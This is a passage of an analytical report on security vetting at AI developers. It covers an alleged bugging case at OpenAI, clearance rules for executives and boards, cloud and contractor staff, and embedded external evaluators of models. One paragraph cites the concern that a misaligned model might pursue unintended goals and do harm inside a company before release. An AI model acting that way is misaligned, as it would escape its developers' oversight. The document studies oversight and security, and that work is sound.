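Government vetting would have been poorly suited to preventing the theft that xAI alleges. An investigator looking for foreign influence has no reason to object to an engineer who might later join another American company. A large share sale could appear in financial records, but it means little when many employees in the industry own valuable stock. xAI was better placed than any agency to notice a share sale, unusual copying and a resignation happening close together.

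The government still has some interest in where researchers go. If they move from a well-protected developer to a careless one, a foreign service can look for the same secrets there. Vetting at the first company doesn't help unless the second has similar protection.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025, for allegedly bugging the company. On 30 September staff had found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority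 to enter it or attend meetings there. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes footage of him planting a recorder on 5 October, after the company had found the first.

Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. They have cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country that month (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

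The evidence of espionage remains disputed. On 24 November a magistrate judge granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to revoke the bond, and a hearing was due on 3 December.

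An ordinary employment check would have confirmed that Alfozan had worked at Meta, which his LinkedIn profile also lists (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). An intelligence agency might have known about the alleged contacts if they began before OpenAI hired him. If they began later, only continuous vetting could have revealed them. Either way, an official would have had to judge whether the contacts were innocent, as a foreign national's contacts with people in his own government often are.

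The case also shows a gap in vetting people by their authorised access. Alfozan allegedly wanted to hear conversations he was not authorised to hear. If OpenAI had vetted only the people allowed into executive meetings, it would not have checked him unless his job required vetting for another reason. A locked door and regular searches for recorders would have protected the room more directly. The researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) similarly concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access.

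An earlier case shows more clearly how a state can recruit people who already work for a company. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes how Saudi officials approached two Twitter employees, who gave them private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, but the other employee, Ali Alzabarah, had left for Saudi Arabia years before.

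All these cases involve files, private data or a recorder, which leave traces that investigators can find. A researcher who memorises a training recipe and describes it to someone abroad leaves almost none. Court records therefore can't show how often this happens, and probably make it look rarer than it is. Because a company has few chances to catch a leak of this kind afterwards, there is reason to vet the people who know the most valuable secrets.

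### What makes company knowledge secret

The holder of a security clearance signs an agreement to protect classified information, but the clearance does not make a company's training recipe classified. Under the executive order that governs classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A cleared researcher who reveals an ordinary commercial technique may lose the clearance but has not broken the laws that protect classified information.

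Trade-secret law protects the technique instead. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner can sue a thief, and prosecutors can seek up to 10 years in prison for each count of theft or 15 for economic espionage. A company that posts its techniques in open chat channels may struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable measures. Need-to-know rules and access logs can therefore help in court as well as prevent leaks.

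A non-disclosure agreement adds a contractual duty that can continue after the employee leaves. Neither the agreement nor trade-secret law covers a person's general skill, which is hard to separate from trade secrets in AI research. Suppose a researcher learns from an expensive failed experiment that a certain method stops working in large models. The result may be a trade secret, but she will still know it at her next job and may avoid the method without telling anyone why.

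Some employers address this with non-compete clauses, which bar former employees from working for a rival for a fixed period. California voids nearly all such clauses, including those that employees signed in other states. Federal trade-secret law also prevents courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. A researcher can therefore leave one developer on Friday and join another on Monday, with the current recipe still fresh in memory. Employers have more freedom in Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some AI staff there to non-competes of up to a year.

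Government vetting wouldn't change any of this. An agency can withdraw a clearance, but a researcher who quits no longer needs one to work on commercial models elsewhere.

### When Congress made private knowledge secret

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule that private knowledge stays outside the classification system. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing the materials they need, and using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, whoever that person is. People normally need a clearance to receive it.

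The government has rarely applied the category to private work. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the article together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeal court decided whether the law was compatible with free speech. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

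A similar law for AI would solve some problems that vetting does not. Researchers would still be bound to secrecy after changing companies, and an agency could sponsor a clearance for someone because they knew a restricted technique. Developers would no longer depend on proving in a civil suit that a rival had used their secret.

But Congress would find the class much harder to define. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project and had a fairly narrow purpose. AI techniques come from companies and universities in many countries, and a method that improves a frontier model may also improve a translation program. A broad definition would make ordinary machine-learning research legally risky in the United States, while foreign researchers could still publish the same ideas. A narrow one, perhaps limited to complete recipes for the most capable models, would be more workable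 but would leave out many valuable individual techniques.

### How long a secret is worth keeping

Sceptics argue that AI secrets spread too easily and go out of date too quickly to be worth protecting by vetting people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that attempts to stop it spreading are unlikely to last. They are criticising non-proliferation policy in general, but their argument applies to vetting too. If a rival will find a technique within weeks, or hire someone who knows it, the developer gains little by vetting everyone on the team.

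In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that leading American companies were developing the most important techniques in secret, and that a lead in algorithms could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He thought leaks of these techniques were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and called for much stricter vetting of staff.

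Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take neither side. They write that a secret can lose value because better techniques replace it or because someone else discovers it, though some secrets keep their value for years. They also consider it an open question whether society is better off restricting techniques that improve AI broadly or letting them spread.

The rate of progress gives a rough estimate of what a delay is worth. If the computing needed for a given level of performance is still halving every eight months, a rival whose methods are three months out of date needs about 1.3 times as much computing as the leader, rising to 1.7 times at six months and 2.8 times at a year. For a training run that costs the leader $1 billion, a six-month delay would cost the rival roughly $700 million extra, enough to fund a great many background investigations. These figures apply to a complete recipe,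 and a single technique would usually be worth much less.

The rival's supply of chips matters as much as the age of the secret. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A rival that could expand its computing at that rate would make up for a six-month lag in algorithms in less than four months, but one that can't buy enough chips might not make up for it at all. Secrets are therefore worth most to states under export controls.

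The example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek partly supports both sides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while using about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better algorithms. But DeepSeek devised many of its techniques itself and published them, and vetting people in California could not have prevented that.

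A spy who stays at a developer can do more harm than the sceptics allow, though they are right about many individual secrets. A researcher who changes jobs takes only what they know on their last day, and that knowledge then begins to age. A spy who remains for three years can pass on each new technique as colleagues discover it, including the few that rivals would not have found for a long time. Because the person being vetted will learn dozens of techniques over several years, an investigation may be worthwhile even if it outlasts any one of them.

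Vetting is weakest after an employee leaves, because continuous vetting normally stops when the job ends but the person still knows the current recipe. The company can cut off access to new secrets as soon as someone gives notice, remind them which techniques their agreement covers, and ask them to report suspicious approaches.

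## Should executives and board members be vetted?

The chief executive of an AI developer may not have permission to copy model weights or change an access list, but the people with that permission work for the chief executive. If the chief executive orders them to send the weights to a partner's new data centre by Friday, two engineers can approve the transfer in the usual way, and it will look normal in the logs.

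An executive without technical access cannot take anything without involving at least one other person, but this protects a company less than a normal two-person rule does. An engineer can refuse a strange request from a colleague, but will probably assume that a chief executive making the same request has a business reason. The security team can object, but its head usually reports to an executive who can overrule the objection.

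Executives also hear secrets from every compartment, because they decide which projects get computers and staff. A chief executive may be unable to reproduce a training recipe but will know which expensive ideas worked and which failed, and a rival could save months by learning that. Directors usually know less. They see budgets, test results and plans, and their main powers are choosing the chief executive and approving deals that give outsiders access.

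### The recorder in the executive conference room

OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September 2026 in a room where its executives talked. Meetings there frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's summary of the criminal complaint, published when it announced the case on 13 October. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and it was unclear at the time of the announcement what, if anything, it had captured, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026).

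Prosecutors accuse the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan of planting the recorder, but no court has tried the charge. KQED described the footage as showing him plant a recorder, but a caption in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes him as looking behind the television where a device had been. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor), but the November ruling granted him release on bond.

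A court filing cited by AsiaOne alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne also reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. A job offer would explain his contact with the royal without any espionage, though it wouldn't explain why he had a recorder.

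Vetting the executives would not have kept the recorder out, but a clearance could help them, because officials could then warn them about the people they will meet. The duty to report foreign contacts would be less useful. A chief executive who raises money and builds data centres abroad meets foreign officials all the time, so a suspicious contact would be hard to pick out.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

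Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, including with top executives and the board. Some staff thought the controls were so lax that a foreign government could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. They complained, for example, that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. Some left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

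OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. According to the report, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, has recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One person said that in August he moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure.

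Most of the critics are anonymous, and some of their complaints concern practices that OpenAI has since changed. But both accounts show that security depended on senior managers' priorities. Vetting would not have changed those priorities, because the guidelines for clearances cover a person's own mishandling of protected information, and an executive who spends too little on security for business reasons could easily pass. A company can guard against that by requiring a board committee to approve any exception to its most important controls, in writing and with the security chief present. Vetting is meant to catch the rarer executive who is working for a foreign state or giving in to its threats.

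### Which officials a defence contractor must clear

The US government already vets senior managers at companies that do classified work. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, and they apply to any company with a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires three officials to hold clearances at the same level as the company's:

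- The senior management official, usually the chief executive, is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information.
- The insider threat programme senior official runs the programme for detecting dangerous insiders.

One person can hold more than one of these posts. At a company cleared for Top Secret work, each of these officials needs a Top Secret clearance. The senior management official must also make decisions based on classified threat reports, which is a good reason to clear a chief executive even if they don't otherwise need access to secret documents.

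The company must also list its other key management personnel. These include anyone with a majority interest and anyone with "direct or indirect authority" to influence how the company is run or how it performs classified work. The supervising agency (the Defense Department, for most contractors) can either require these people to hold clearances or let the company exclude them.

To exclude someone, the board passes a formal resolution and sends the agency a copy. The resolution must state that the named person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" all classified information disclosed to the company, and that their position would not let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in classified contracts. A narrower resolution excludes the person only from higher classification levels, so a finance chief with a Secret clearance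 can stay on at a company cleared for Top Secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar rule, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, for the companies it oversees. The senior management official and the security officer "must always be cleared", but boards can exclude other senior officials, including trustees, by name.

### When an official cannot get a clearance

A company cannot avoid vetting its senior management official and two security officials by excluding them from access to classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company loses its own eligibility if any of the three loses theirs.

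A new chief executive can take over before the investigation ends if the board temporarily excludes them from classified information and an employee with the right clearance does the security part of the job. This arrangement can last only until the government decides, and it is not allowed for the two security posts.

If the government refuses the clearance, the company has to put someone else in the post or give up classified work. The agency can invalidate the company's eligibility, which stops the company from bidding for new classified contracts but may let it finish existing ones. The agency can also revoke the eligibility, after which the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. Some newly cleared officials have only temporary eligibility, which the Code of Federal Regulations allows the agency to withdraw if damaging information turns up. The company must then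 remove the official from the post or lose any temporary eligibility of its own, and nobody can appeal the withdrawal.

### A founder, a trust and two foreign funds

Many AI developers have more complicated ownership than a typical defence contractor. Suppose one of them wants Top Secret contracts. Its chief executive is a founder born abroad. A nonprofit trust with five trustees appoints four of the seven directors. One foreign investment fund owns 12 percent of the shares and appoints a director, and another owns 6 percent and appoints nobody. The contractor rules would probably apply like this:

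| Who | Source of power | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | Runs the company | Top Secret clearance |
| Head of research | Decides which models to train | Clearance, or exclusion if the agency agrees |
| Directors named by the trust | Hold four of seven votes | Clearance or exclusion, case by case |
| Trustees | Choose most of the board | Clearance or exclusion by name |
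| Fund with 12 percent | Appoints one director | Security control agreement |
| Fund with 6 percent | Votes its shares | Board resolution |

A founder born abroad can get an ordinary security clearance, but must be a US citizen. An adjudicator will look at a naturalized founder's family, property and business ties abroad and decide whether they create too much risk. The government sometimes gives a non-citizen limited access to classified information when a contract urgently needs unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available, but this never includes Top Secret or intelligence information.

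The company could name another executive as senior management official and exclude the founder. But the board would have to certify that the founder can't harm the classified contracts, which would be hard to believe if the founder sets the budget and can dismiss that official. Putting the classified work in a subsidiary with its own chief would be more realistic. The government decides on a parent and a subsidiary separately, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) includes a resolution for excluding a parent organisation.

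The trustees don't work at the company, but they have indirect authority over it because they can change most of the board. If they meet a few times a year and never see technical plans, it is simple to keep classified information from them. They might still be able to "adversely affect" the company's practices by appointing directors who want to cut spending on security. The agency would probably look at how quickly the trustees can replace a director and whether anyone else has to agree.

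For the funds, the government asks whether a foreign investor has power over the company that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* counts the ability to influence the choice of even one director as a means of such power, whether or not the investor has used it. The remedy depends on the investor's rights. In an example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a board resolution may be enough for a British national who has 10 percent of the voting stock but no right to a board seat. The 6 percent fund is in the same position. But contract terms can matter more than the size of the stake. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, foreign holdings of 5 percent or more can need mitigation, and a right to veto board decisions may call for a stronger remedy.

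Because the fund with a 12 percent stake has a board seat, the company would probably need a security control agreement. It would have to appoint at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen living in the United States who has no earlier ties to the company or the fund. This director and the cleared executives would form an oversight group, with the company's security officer attending as its principal adviser. The supervising agency would meet the group at least once a year. A developer with no foreign investors could also benefit from this arrangement, because it gives the security officer regular access to directors who don't owe their jobs to the chief executive.

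A foreign fund that effectively controlled the company would face stricter requirements. It could keep a minority of the board under a special security agreement, but the government would have to make a further decision before the company could work with Top Secret information. The fund could instead hand its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government approves. It would still receive its profits and could keep a say over a few matters, such as a merger or sale of the company.

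All these measures protect classified information but not a commercial model's weights. A director could be excluded from every classified contract and still receive a slide deck on the next training run. A developer would need its own resolution listing the directors, trustees and investors' representatives who will not see the weights, the complete training recipe or the details of its security. It could do this without government help by preparing separate board papers and recording who receives which.

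This would also shrink the group that needs vetting. Suppose the developer has ten senior executives, two of whom are directors, plus five other directors and five trustees, for a total of 20 people. The strongest candidates for vetting are the six who can order or approve dangerous access, or who know the most valuable secrets: the founder, the heads of research, infrastructure and security, and two directors who oversee security and approve exceptions. The other 14 would not need government vetting as long as the company kept the secrets from them in practice and the controls didn't depend on them.

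### Elon Musk's clearance at SpaceX

Elon Musk is the best-known recent example of a technology chief executive whose security clearance is too low for some of his company's work. His company SpaceX builds rockets and satellites for the US military and intelligence agencies. He has held a Top Secret clearance since 2022, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites*. Futurism reported that it took years to obtain after he smoked cannabis on a podcast in 2018.

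Some of SpaceX's projects require approval beyond that clearance. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised senior executives not to seek this approval for Musk. He would have had to answer questions about drug use and his contacts with foreign nationals (quoted in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance*, 2024). The lawyers also warned that applying could put his existing clearance at risk, according to Dodds in The Independent. As a result, Musk had limited knowledge of his own company's military and intelligence work (Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*), and he could not enter some rooms at its headquarters.

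These details come from unnamed people, and they describe advice from the company's lawyers, not a refusal by the government. They still suggest that a large contractor can keep its chief executive out of important projects without losing the work. The arrangement suits SpaceX better than it would suit an AI developer. A rocket company's chief can plan a launch without knowing what the satellite will do, but an AI developer's chief would probably need to know which techniques work to decide how to spend billions of dollars on training.

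### Could vetting decide who runs a company?

An agency that can refuse a clearance to a chief executive has some control over who gets the job. A defence contractor accepts this in order to do classified work, and can give up that work if the control becomes unacceptable. If the government required vetting for anyone training frontier models, a developer could avoid it only by no longer training them, and an official could delay or reject a chief executive who had criticised the administration.

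For commercial work, the danger is smaller if the agency only makes recommendations about access, as Just Security suggests, and the board still chooses the chief executive. The board could then ignore a serious warning, but that risk seems acceptable while vetting is voluntary. The SpaceX case suggests that vetting can affect a company's leadership even without a refusal, since the lawyers reportedly advised against applying because they feared the questions.

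### Does exclusion work on someone powerful?

Even with a resolution in place, an excluded founder can ask cleared employees about the project and promote those who answer. In a defence company, the law on classified information gives employees a strong reason to refuse. At an AI developer, an employee who answered would break only a company rule, which the founder may be responsible for enforcing.

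The board may not help much either if the founder controls it. An oversight group like the one for foreign investors would help, and the company could send every exception request through a system that the founder's staff do not run. These measures would make improper requests easier to discover later, but a private conversation would still leave no record. Exclusion is therefore reasonable for a trustee or an investor's representative, who seldom meets the researchers, but weak for a founder who works with them every day.

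### When a founder fails

A company can move an engineer who fails vetting to another team, but it may have nowhere to move a founder. Some founders control most of the votes, and some have the loyalty of staff the company needs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for reasons unrelated to vetting, most of the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

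A founder who fails vetting could keep the title but lose some access. A different executive, who is cleared and answers to the board, would approve any copying of the model weights and any exceptions to the controls. If the founder has enough votes to dismiss that executive, the company could adapt the arrangement used for foreign owners and transfer the founder's voting rights to cleared citizens. The founder would have to agree to this, and few would do so willingly.

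The right response also depends on why the founder failed the check. Past drug use or close relatives abroad may concern an adjudicator without showing that the founder has betrayed anyone, and a second approver may be enough to manage the risk. If a board learned that the founder had taken secret payments from a foreign government, it would have to try to remove the founder, even if doing so badly harmed the company. Boards have the most freedom when they appoint a new chief executive, and they can make the offer conditional on passing the check.

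## Do contractors, cloud staff and outside evaluators count?

A developer that lists only its own employees for vetting will miss outsiders who have the same access. It may rent computers from a cloud company, keep others in a building that someone else runs, and hire outside firms to label data, write software and provide guards. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both worked for contractors when they took the NSA's documents, and the people who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work came from data-labelling firms. The four questions about a job apply to outsiders too, because the answers don't depend on who employs the person.

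### What outsiders can reach

Engineers at a cloud provider can have the most dangerous access of any outside group. When a developer rents machines, these engineers control the software beneath the developer's own programs, and someone with full control of that software may be able to read the weights from memory. The main technical defence is confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program's data so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes gaps in what current AI chips offer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation depends on protections in the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. While these gaps remain, a cloud engineer with full control of machines that hold the weights needs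 the same vetting as the developer's own cluster administrators.

Data-centre technicians replace failed parts, often without having accounts on the machines. A stolen drive is of little use if the developer has encrypted it and keeps the keys elsewhere. Reading the memory of a running server takes more skill and time, but a trained agent who is alone with the machines overnight might have both. Guards seldom touch the servers, though they can let an intruder in.

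Cleaners and maintenance crews usually can't log in to anything, but they may be alone in rooms that most employees can't enter. Planting a recorder like the one at OpenAI takes a minute or two and requires no technical access. A company could have its most sensitive rooms cleaned during the working day, with an employee present. It would then have little reason to investigate the whole crew, whose members may change every few months.

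Hardware vendors can do damage before a machine arrives by adding a hidden component or weakening a security feature. Many of the people who make AI chips work in Taiwan and other places where US officials couldn't easily investigate them, so testing the chips is more practical than vetting the workers. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for instance to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware (the low-level software built into a device).

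Contractors who write software for the protected machines could hide a program that copies the weights, as a dishonest build engineer could. A developer can identify these contractors, which is often impossible with the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A contributor known only as Jia Tan had planted it after winning the maintainer's trust over more than two years. No user could have vetted Jia Tan, so the only defence was to examine the code.

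### A sensitivity level or an escort

Under the SL5 draft, employees of outside companies that develop systems or critical components for the AI developer get a sensitivity level, just as the developer's own staff do. Sensitivity levels are the task force's five private vetting tiers. The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which suggests having the supplier list everyone authorised to work on the system and looking into who owns the supplier.

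Visitors without SenL-5, the top sensitivity level, must stay with a SenL-5 holder in the draft's Red Zones, the hardened areas that contain every machine able to reach the protected models and secrets. This applies to vendors and even to employees at SenL-4, and the company logs everything they do. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. The company awards these levels itself, so a SenL-5 holder doesn't necessarily have a government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5.

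Escorts make most sense for occasional visitors. A technician who comes for two hours a month takes up 24 hours of an escort's time a year, but a full-time technician would take up about 2,000, and vetting them would be cheaper. The escort also has to understand the work, because someone who can't tell a repair command from one that copies the weights will not prevent a theft. Critics found this weakness in Microsoft's use of escorts to supervise foreign engineers on Pentagon systems.

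### How defence contracts pass vetting to suppliers

A defence contractor that wants another firm to build part of a classified system must confirm that the firm has a facility clearance at the right level before sharing anything classified with it. If the firm has no clearance, the contractor can sponsor it for one, and the firm must then have its senior management official and security officers cleared. The subcontract must specify what is classified and how to protect it. A subcontractor that wants to give some of the classified work to a third firm must follow the same steps.

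For security purposes, the rules treat an individual consultant as an employee of the company that uses them. Companies may request clearances only for as many people as the work requires, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

An AI developer can copy the contractual part of this system. Thiergart and colleagues want security terms to apply to relevant subcontractors throughout the supply chain, with checks on suppliers several steps removed from the developer. But a contract can't give a supplier access to the government records used in an official investigation. Cloud companies are a partial exception, because some of their staff need a tier 3 investigation under the new defence rules. A developer could ask its cloud provider to assign those people to the machines it uses, although the government would still be vetting them for government work.

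### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and check whether a developer's safety claims are true. Until recently they often worked remotely. In June 2026 METR, the nonprofit that surveyed developers' safety policies, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that let it query the model and read its raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. An evaluator with this kind of access needs little screening against theft, as is true of employees who only query a model.

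Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, argues for much deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might do harm inside the company long before release.

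Anthropic has accepted much of this argument. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members have company hardware, a workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

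The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. It considers architecture details particularly damaging if leaked and usually of little relevance to risk, though staff can share them with explicit internal approval. The contract also separates the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. 春夏冬's account of these terms mentions no background check.

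METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR may still disclose how much access it had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

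If that description is right, the evaluators have seen information that a foreign intelligence service would want. They probably don't know a complete training recipe, since Anthropic withholds the architecture, but they may know several valuable parts of one. They should undergo the same check as Anthropic employees who know the same things, not a stricter one because METR pays them.

Evaluators can also be attractive targets because they work with several developers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR says its precautions include using animal codenames for unreleased models and letting only the researchers evaluating a model see its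 outputs. These measures reduce careless leaks but do little against a spy on the evaluation team.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

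The published terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team, with some exclusions | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
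| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in agreed categories | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must review and approve the embedded staff before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The announcement doesn't specify what records OpenAI will check or mention government vetting.

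Transluce also acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". In September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access for outside evaluators. AI safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it doesn't meet the commitment.

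Narrow access makes an evaluator less useful but also reduces the need for vetting. If Transluce's staff can only query models and read selected files on OpenAI's devices, the company's own screening should be enough, unless those files contain important secrets. Goodfire's researchers may need a much deeper check because they will do interpretability research. If OpenAI's interpretability tools expose the full weights, these researchers belong in the same vetted group as employees who can copy the weights.

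Full government vetting would also be hard to fit into evaluators' schedules. A four-month investigation would outlast Transluce's pilot and use up all the time planned for Apollo's. Evaluators would therefore need approval before a project began, which is difficult under a system like the one for defence contractors, which bans keeping cleared staff in reserve.

### Choosing one's own critics

Vetting evaluators protects a developer's secrets, but whoever can refuse approval has some control over who examines the company. A developer with that power could reject the person most likely to find an embarrassing flaw and give "confidentiality" as the reason. It might never have to, because an evaluation organization that wants to keep its access has an incentive to nominate people the company will like.

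Requiring government approval would shift this power to officials, who might want to exclude an evaluator who has criticised the administration or the military's use of a model. A clearance would also normally require US citizenship, which could exclude evaluators at Apollo Research, which started in London, without any evidence against them. People with access to compartmented intelligence must let the government review certain writings before publication, so giving evaluators that access could subject their reports to another censor.

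A developer still has a legitimate reason to refuse someone with undisclosed ties to a foreign intelligence service, and even well-meaning evaluators can be bribed or extorted. Checks for conflicts of interest can also protect the public from evaluators who are too friendly with the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But the company being evaluated is a poor judge of whether its evaluator is too friendly. The evaluator's organisation or an outside body should decide that, and the developer could check only for security risks.

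### Access rules and an appeal

The developer could publish its grounds for refusing evaluators before it knows whom it will be asked to admit. Concealed foreign ties and earlier leaks would be reasonable grounds, but past criticism of the company would not. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published guidance for assessors, including a principle that gives the company time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI could publish rules for approving people in the same way.

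The evaluating organisation should then choose its own team, and the developer should have to give written reasons for each refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. If that right also covered staff selection, an evaluator could report that a company had refused three of its six nominees, without naming them or revealing private details from their files.

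A refused evaluator also needs someone to appeal to. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions "or other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording seems broad enough to cover the rejection of a Transluce employee. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce will assess, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. A panel appointed jointly by the developer and the evaluators would be more independent. Some of its members would need clearances if the government based a refusal on classified evidence. The panel would also have to decide within days to be useful to a six-week project.

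While the panel considered a case, the evaluator could work with less sensitive material or under escort. If the panel upheld the refusal, the evaluator's organisation could send someone else. The developer might still be able to end the arrangement, which is Gyges's strongest objection to treating METR as a check on Anthropic. A contract with a fixed term and limited grounds for cancellation would make it harder for a developer to remove its evaluators after an unwelcome report.

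## How do higher security levels change who must be vetted?

As a developer tightens its security, it usually gives fewer people access to the model weights, which reduces the need for vetting up to a point. But at SL5 the protected area includes offices as well as server rooms, so people who never work with the weights may need the deepest check to reach their desks.

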